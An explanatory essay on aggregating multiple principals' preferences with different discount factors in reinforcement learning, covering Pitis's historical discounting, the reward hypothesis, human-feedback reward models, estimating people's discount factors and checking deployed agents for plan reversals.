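Pitis tests historical discounting on a version of the example in which preferences drift. Over the first ten steps, the fresh weight on the old play objective falls from 1 to 0, while the fresh weight on a new objective for occasional play rises from 0 to 1. The fresh weight on work stays at 1. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play, but only if the agent has not played in the previous nine days.

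The table shows the agent's behaviour and the value to the first decision-maker, as Pitis reports them. The last column, calculated from the same rewards, shows the value to the decision-maker at step 10, when the change is complete.

| $\eta$ | Behaviour | Value to the first decision-maker | Value to the one at step 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 | 3.201 |
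| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 | 3.249 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 | 3.181 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 | 3.070 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 | 3.004 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 | 3.000 |

The agent resumes playing once the new objective's weight is above 0.6, because a day of play is then worth more than the 0.3 from work. When $\eta$ and $\gamma_\Sigma$ are both 0.9, this first happens at step 15.

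Pitis emphasises that a high $\eta$ keeps almost all of the first decision-maker's value and still lets the agent adopt the new preferences eventually. Raising $\eta$ from 0.9 to 0.98 gives the first decision-maker another 0.093, but the one at step 10 loses 0.177 (last column) because the agent takes longer to adopt the new preferences. The later decision-maker also does worse with no memory at all ($\eta=0$) than with $\eta=0.5$, because the agent plays for five days at the start and the next rewarded day of play then comes later.

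### What blending gives up

Pitis describes historical discounting as "almost" dynamically consistent. That is true of the value to the first decision-maker, but single choices can still reverse completely. Suppose preferences are unchanged, $\eta$ is 0.98, $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9, and a festival makes play worth 10 at step 20. On the first day, the agent plans to work through the festival, because the original plan gives play a relative weight of only 0.000008 at step 20. When that step arrives, the blended weight on play is about 0.044. Playing is then worth 0.44, more than the 0.30 from work, so the agent goes to the festival. Judged from the first day, the change loses only about 0.036 of value, but anyone who relied on the agent to work that day will be disappointed.

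Blending also can't distinguish changed preferences from ordinary impatience. If nobody's preferences change, the fresh weights are the original ones, and mixing them in restores some of the impatient principal's influence. In the twins' case, the formula would still transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, only more gradually than a full reset.

No axiom determines $\eta$, and a value that works in one problem may fail in another. In the hotel example, let $\gamma_\Sigma$ be 2/3 and suppose the owners plan each year as if they would never blend again. They renovate once the impatient owner's weight is 0.4 or less. If $\eta$ is at least about 0.84, they renovate after two years, as first planned. Between 0.75 and 0.84 they renovate later, and at 0.75 or below they never do. With an $\eta$ of 0.7, therefore, the work-and-play agent would work after two days of play, but the owners would never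 renovate the hotel.

A fixed group whose preferences don't change has little reason to set $\eta$ below 1, because blending only brings back reversals that the accumulated weights had removed. If the agent will pass to new owners, a lower value gives them a say without requiring anyone to predict what they will want. The designer still has to decide how quickly the first owners' influence should fade, and should check how the agent behaves with the chosen $\gamma_\Sigma$ before deploying it.

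## What follows for agents trained on one scalar reward

The reward built from accumulated weights is a single number at every step. The impossibility theorem shows that this number cannot depend only on the original state and the action, which does not mean that an agent with several principals needs several numbers. The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because Pitis writes that any "scalarized" approach, meaning one that combines several objectives into one number, is generally insufficient. That is true of approaches that add Markovian rewards with fixed weights, but Pitis's own construction works and also produces one number.

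### What a single number can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it is true. They start from preferences over lotteries of finite histories and assume the usual expected-utility axioms. These axioms give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, and the reward for a further step $t$ can simply be the utility that the step adds:

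$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

In the work-and-play example, this formula gives the same rewards that accumulated weights produce with an aggregate discount factor of 1. So a single number is always enough for preferences that satisfy expected utility, but the agent may have to remember its entire history to calculate it.

A Markovian reward requires one more axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If we put the same step in front of any two histories, the difference in utility between them must shrink by a factor that depends only on that step. The summed values of work and play violate this because a day of play put in front shrinks them by different factors. The value of one further day of play falls from 0.50 to 0.25, a factor of 0.5, while the value of one further day of work falls from 0.30 to 0.27, a factor of 0.9.

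Bowling and colleagues also proved that this axiom is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom, apart from a limit on the size of the factor. The work and play example therefore violates memorylessness too.

### Other goals that no Markovian reward expresses

David Abel and colleagues published counterexamples of a different kind in 2021. In one, an agent has the same two actions in each of two states and should choose a different action in each. For example, a robot should enter a building by one door and leave by the other, but it can use either door first. If a Markovian reward made both of these policies optimal, either door would be optimal on the way in and either would be optimal on the way out, so entering and leaving by the same door would also be optimal. The robot can avoid this problem by remembering which door it used to enter.

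Another of their examples concerns what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. Memory doesn't help there, because two policies that differ only in that state always produce the same history. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that goals concern what happens.

An agent can also need memory when its designer penalizes risk. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the agent should choose the opposite, so it has to remember the first reward.

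Some goals cannot be expressed as a single reward, however much the agent remembers. Suppose a robot should clean as many rooms as possible while breaking at most one cup on average. Its slow plan cleans one room and breaks nothing, while its fast plan cleans three rooms and breaks two cups. The slow plan is better because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose that, with either plan, the robot first tosses a coin and stays in its dock on heads. The fast plan is now better because it breaks one cup on average, which is within the limit, and cleans 1.5 rooms instead of 0.5. This reversal violates independence, which anything that maximises an expected total must satisfy.

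Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a scalar Markovian reward to express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. They found that such rewards cannot express most tasks in any of these classes. Pitis's result is narrower but more surprising, because the principals all have ordinary Markovian rewards and the difficulty appears only when someone adds their values together. In the examples with doors, risk and cups, a single designer's goal already causes the difficulty.

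### Discount factors that express nobody's preference

The theorem is about preferences, but many discount factors in machine learning have little to do with them. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the factor as a fact about a person, while in reinforcement learning it also keeps infinite sums finite and makes value estimates converge, so engineers often tune it. Tessler and Mannor (2020) write in *Reward Tweaking* that deep reinforcement learning tends to become unstable when the agent plans far ahead. A lower factor avoids this instability, but it changes the problem and may lead to poor behaviour on the original task.

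A tuned discount factor can bear no resemblance to anyone's actual patience. If a robot acts 20 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per action, a reward one minute away counts for about 0.000006 of its value, even though the robot's owner would presumably wait a minute for a clean kitchen.

If an engineer has tuned a separate discount factor for each of several objectives, and no principal has a view about delay, adding the resulting values would needlessly reproduce the reversals of the work-and-play agent. The engineer should instead use one factor for all the objectives, which avoids the reversals without overriding anyone's preferences. If the principals do have different views about delay, a common factor overrides at least one of them. Pitis pointed out in 2019 that fixed discounting had worked well for tasks such as games, but that nobody had shown that it suits human preferences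 in general.

### Language models trained on human feedback

Developers commonly train language models by asking people to compare pairs of replies, fitting a reward model to their choices, and training the language model to write replies that score highly. An episode is usually a single reply or a short conversation, and the same discount factor, often 1, applies to everyone's preferences. Hardly anyone cares whether a word appears a few steps earlier or later, so differences in patience have almost no effect within an episode.

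Different discount factors can still affect the comparisons used to train a reward model. Suppose a user asks every morning whether to work that day. During training, some of the people comparing replies judged the consequences of advice by the play objective, and others by the work objective. Both groups discounted those consequences from the day of the advice. If the reward model has learned the sum of the two groups' values, the advice it scores highest is to take today off and start work tomorrow. Each new conversation resets the weights on the two objectives, so the user gets the same advice every morning and never works if they follow it.

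Short episodes prevent reversals within a conversation but reset the weights between conversations, which favours the less patient people. This is a prediction from the theory, not an observed failure of a particular model. It depends on the user asking about the same decision repeatedly, as people often do with saving, studying or maintaining a house but rarely with grammar.

An agent that works on one project for months may have a single long episode. Training it with a shared discount factor of 1 means treating every principal as perfectly patient, whatever they actually prefer. In the work-and-play example, the agent would play every day. A shared factor can therefore settle the disagreement about time without anyone noticing that they made a choice.

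Standard models of human feedback usually assume that a person comparing two stretches of behaviour tends to prefer the one with the higher total reward, and they include no personal discount factor. Bahmani and colleagues (2026) describe decision-making under differing time preferences as "relatively unexplored". Their method gives each principal a separate discount factor, but it plans with known rewards rather than learning a reward model from feedback. Recent methods that learn a discount factor during training tune it to improve performance rather than to match anyone's time preferences.

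### Policies that choose at random

A language model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, while the theorem concerns a fixed ranking of prospects. Pitis extends the results to random choice by assuming an axiom from the psychologist Duncan Luce, which says that the relative odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Each option $a$ then has a positive score $\Omega(a)$, and the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is

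$$\frac{\Omega(a)}{\Omega(a)+\Omega(b)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models to pairwise comparisons. If we define the utility of an option as $V(a)=k\log\Omega(a)$ with $k>0$, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^{V(a)/k}$, which is a softmax policy. For fixed utilities, the agent chooses the best option almost every time when $k$ is small and chooses almost evenly among the options when $k$ is large.

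In practice, the utilities in such models satisfy expected utility and time consistency, and designers often combine objectives by adding their utilities. When the objectives have different discount factors, the impossibility theorem applies, and accumulated weights solve the problem as before.

Pitis calls this extension practical, not normative, because it describes how people build these systems and does not show that they should. Luce's axiom has counterexamples. In the best-known one, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. If the company adds an identical blue bus, the commuter should still take the car about half the time, but the axiom requires the car's share to fall to a third. Matching choices to probabilities can also be irrational. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, always guessing heads is right 70 per cent of the time, while guessing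 heads on 70 per cent of tosses is right only 58 per cent of the time.

In the formula, the aggregate discount factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ rescales all the values at each step. This doesn't affect an agent that always takes the best option, but it does affect one that chooses randomly with a softmax policy, because softmax probabilities depend on the size of the differences between values. The table shows the probability that the work-and-play agent plays when $k$ is 0.1.

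| Aggregate discount factor | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 88% | 40% | Almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 44% | 5% |
| 1 | 88% | 45% | 26% |

With a factor of 1, all the values shrink over time and the agent is choosing almost at random by step 50, whereas with a factor of 0.5 it soon stops making random choices. A designer can fix this by adjusting $k$ in proportion to the values at each step, but has to decide how random the agent should be.

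Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everybody's comparisons also doesn't add up their utilities. Suppose $k$ is 1 and one person values reply A above reply B by 4, while two others value B above A by 1.5 each. A's total is higher by 1. But the first person chooses A 98 per cent of the time and the others choose it 18 per cent of the time, so A wins 45 per cent of all comparisons and the fitted model scores B higher. A designer who wants the summed values has to fit a separate model for each person or group and put their utilities on a common scale.

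### Finding out people's discount factors

The construction with accumulated weights needs a discount factor for every principal. Behaviour is one source of information about these factors. In the hotel example, an owner acting alone would renovate immediately if their factor were above 4/7 and never if it were below, so we can learn only which side of 4/7 the factor is on by watching the owner.

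In *What is your discount factor?*, Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi turn this idea into an algorithm. They assume that we know someone's rewards and complete policy, and that the policy is optimal for some fixed discount factor. The optimal policy changes at finitely many factors, and at each one it changes in only one state. The algorithm compares the observed policy with every policy that differs from it in one state, and solves for the factors at which the two are equally good. It keeps the solutions at which the observed policy is optimal, then tests one factor between each neighbouring pair to see whether the policy is optimal there too.

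The resulting range can be wide. In a four-state example, the optimal policy changes at discount factors of 0.38 and 0.91, so someone who follows the middle policy could have any factor in between. To narrow the range, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues observed a simulated agent in 20 versions of an environment and kept only the factors consistent with all of its policies. The agent's true factor was 0.9. To two decimal places, the estimated range was 0.90 to 0.90 with 10 or 100 states, and 0.87 to 0.91 with 50. A 2026 follow-up, which Bahmani and colleagues cite, changes the rewards to learn the factor.

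People make mistakes, and even small ones greatly affect what we can infer about their discount factors. In the four-state example, one policy is optimal only for factors above 0.91. If we assume only that a person's policy achieves at least 90 per cent of the best value, the same behaviour fits any factor from 0.09 upward, so it tells us almost nothing about which factor the person has.

Surveys are the usual alternative. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a question that offers 6 dollars in six weeks or a smaller sum in five. If $x$ is the lowest sum for which someone prefers the earlier payment, the yearly discount rate is

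$$\left(\frac{6}{x}\right)^{52}-1.$$

Someone who switches at 5.75 dollars has a yearly discount rate of 814 per cent, or a yearly discount factor of 0.11. Someone who switches at 5.50 has a rate of about 9,130 per cent and a factor of 0.01. The next option above 5.75 is 6.00, which gives a rate of zero. A 25-cent difference over one week therefore becomes a very large difference over a year. The dataset averages the result with two similar questions, but a designer should still ask about delays close to those the agent will face.

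A single discount factor may also fail to describe the person. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) uses the beta-delta model, in which any delay multiplies a reward's value by $\beta$, and each month of delay also multiplies it by $\delta$. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.95, a choice between today and next month suggests a monthly factor of 0.665, but a choice between next month and the month after suggests 0.95. The designer has to ask about both kinds of choice, then decide whether the agent should act on the person's present bias or only on their long-run preference.

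Estimates depend on the method too. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), adding response times to choice data raised the estimated discount factor for almost 90 per cent of 100 decision-makers. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that a factor fitted to behaviour may be an artefact of the method and not something the person holds. Cheung (2024), in *Time preference*, concludes that there is no gold-standard method. A designer should therefore use a range of discount factors for each principal.

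### Comparable scales and weights

The designer also has to compare one principal's values with another's, even if every aggregation weight is set to 1. Bahmani and colleagues point out that a weight can be absorbed into a principal's rewards, so equal weights are meaningful only if the rewards are on a common scale.

Two natural ways of choosing the scale give different results when principals differ in patience. One is to rescale the daily rewards so that each principal's best day is worth 1. In the work-and-play example, play and work are then equally good on the first day, and work is better on every later day. The other is to rescale the total values so that each principal's best future is worth 1. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever 1.00, so this divides the work objective's values by 3 and leaves the play objective's unchanged. The agent then plays for three days before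 starting work.

The second method reduces the influence of patient principals. A patient principal's total is large because it includes many future days, so dividing by that total lowers the weight of each day. Someone might defend this as giving each principal equal influence over the whole plan, or reject it as a penalty for caring about the future. The choice is ethical, and a designer should make it before seeing which plan it favours.

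### When the principals disagree about probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. If they don't, the weights can change over time even when everyone has the same discount factor. Andrew Critch described this effect in 2017, and Desai, Critch and Russell developed it in 2018 for agents that several principals build together.

Suppose the robot has time tomorrow for either Alice's job, worth 10 to her, or Bob's, worth 12 to him. Alice thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent, and Bob thinks it is 20 per cent. The robot could promise to do Alice's job if it rains and Bob's if it doesn't. Alice values the promise at 8 and Bob at 9.6, for a total of 17.6, compared with 12 for always doing Bob's job. Both like the promise because each thinks the weather will probably favour them.

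If it rains, keeping the promise means giving Alice's value a weight of 0.8 and Bob's a weight of 0.2, the probabilities that they gave to rain. Alice's job then counts for 8 and Bob's for 2.4. After a second rainy day with the same forecasts, the ratio of their weights would be 16 to 1. In general, if principal $i$ gave probability $P_i(o)$ to the observation $o$ that follows an action, the update becomes

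$$y_i\;\leftarrow\;y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i\,P_i(o)}{\gamma_\Sigma}.$$

Over time, influence shifts towards patient principals and those whose predictions come true. A reward that depends only on the original state cannot represent either shift.

The shift caused by beliefs is less clearly desirable for a designer. Suppose the robot has better weather data and knows that the chance of rain is 80 per cent. By its own forecast, the promise is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4, less than the 12 from always doing Bob's job. Pitis likewise criticises the approach of Desai and colleagues as socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than its principals, and suggests trying to unify the probabilities instead. Here, the robot could show Alice and Bob its forecast before they agree to anything. If Bob accepted the forecast, he would no longer want the bet.

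### Checking a deployed agent

A designer can look for these problems without knowing how the agent represents its reward. One check is to offer the same choice on different dates and compare the agent's answers with its earlier plans. The designer can ask the agent on Monday what it will do on Tuesday, see what it does on Tuesday, and repeat this for several days. Two comparisons distinguish the main designs in the work-and-play example.

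| Design | Makes the same choice every day | Does what it planned the day before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markovian reward with one discount factor | Yes | Yes |
| Summed values with fresh weights each day | Yes | No |
| Accumulated weights | No | Yes |

An agent can therefore change its answer between dates without being at fault. The warning sign is that it abandons a plan without having learned anything new. The tester has to keep the circumstances the same and must not restart the agent between dates, because a restart may erase the accumulated weights and create the fault the tester is looking for.

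Repeated postponement is easier to spot in ordinary records. The designer can log the date the agent expects to start each long task. In the hotel example, an agent with accumulated weights expects to renovate in two years, then in one year, and then renovates. An agent that resets the weights always expects to renovate two years from now. The log should also include the agent's predicted value, because an agent that keeps postponing never achieves it.

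New information can justify a delay, so the designer should check whether any arrived before each postponement. The designer also cannot use the log to detect a Markovian reward that imposed the wrong time preference from the start, because an agent trained on that reward will still keep to its plans.

The designer can find that problem by varying the assumed discount factors and recalculating the best plan. Bahmani and colleagues did this for the hotel and mapped the best waiting time for every pair of factors. The table gives some values from the hotel's formula, with the impatient owner's factor fixed at 1/3. The last column shows the total welfare, in millions of dollars, if the agent follows each plan but the patient owner's true factor is 2/3.

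| Assumed factor of the patient owner | Best waiting time | Total if the true factor is 2/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 4 years | 13.86 |
| 2/3 | 2 years | 14.11 |
| 0.70 | 1 year | 14.00 |
| 0.85 | None | 13.00 |

The impatient owner's discount factor matters much less than the patient owner's. With the patient owner's factor at 2/3, the best plan is to wait two years whether the impatient owner's is 0.2 or 0.4. If the designer can ask only a few more questions, the designer should ask the patient owner. Assuming a value between 0.60 and 0.70 for the patient owner's factor costs at most 0.25 million, but assuming 0.85 costs 1.11 million and leaves the owners worse off than if they had never renovated.
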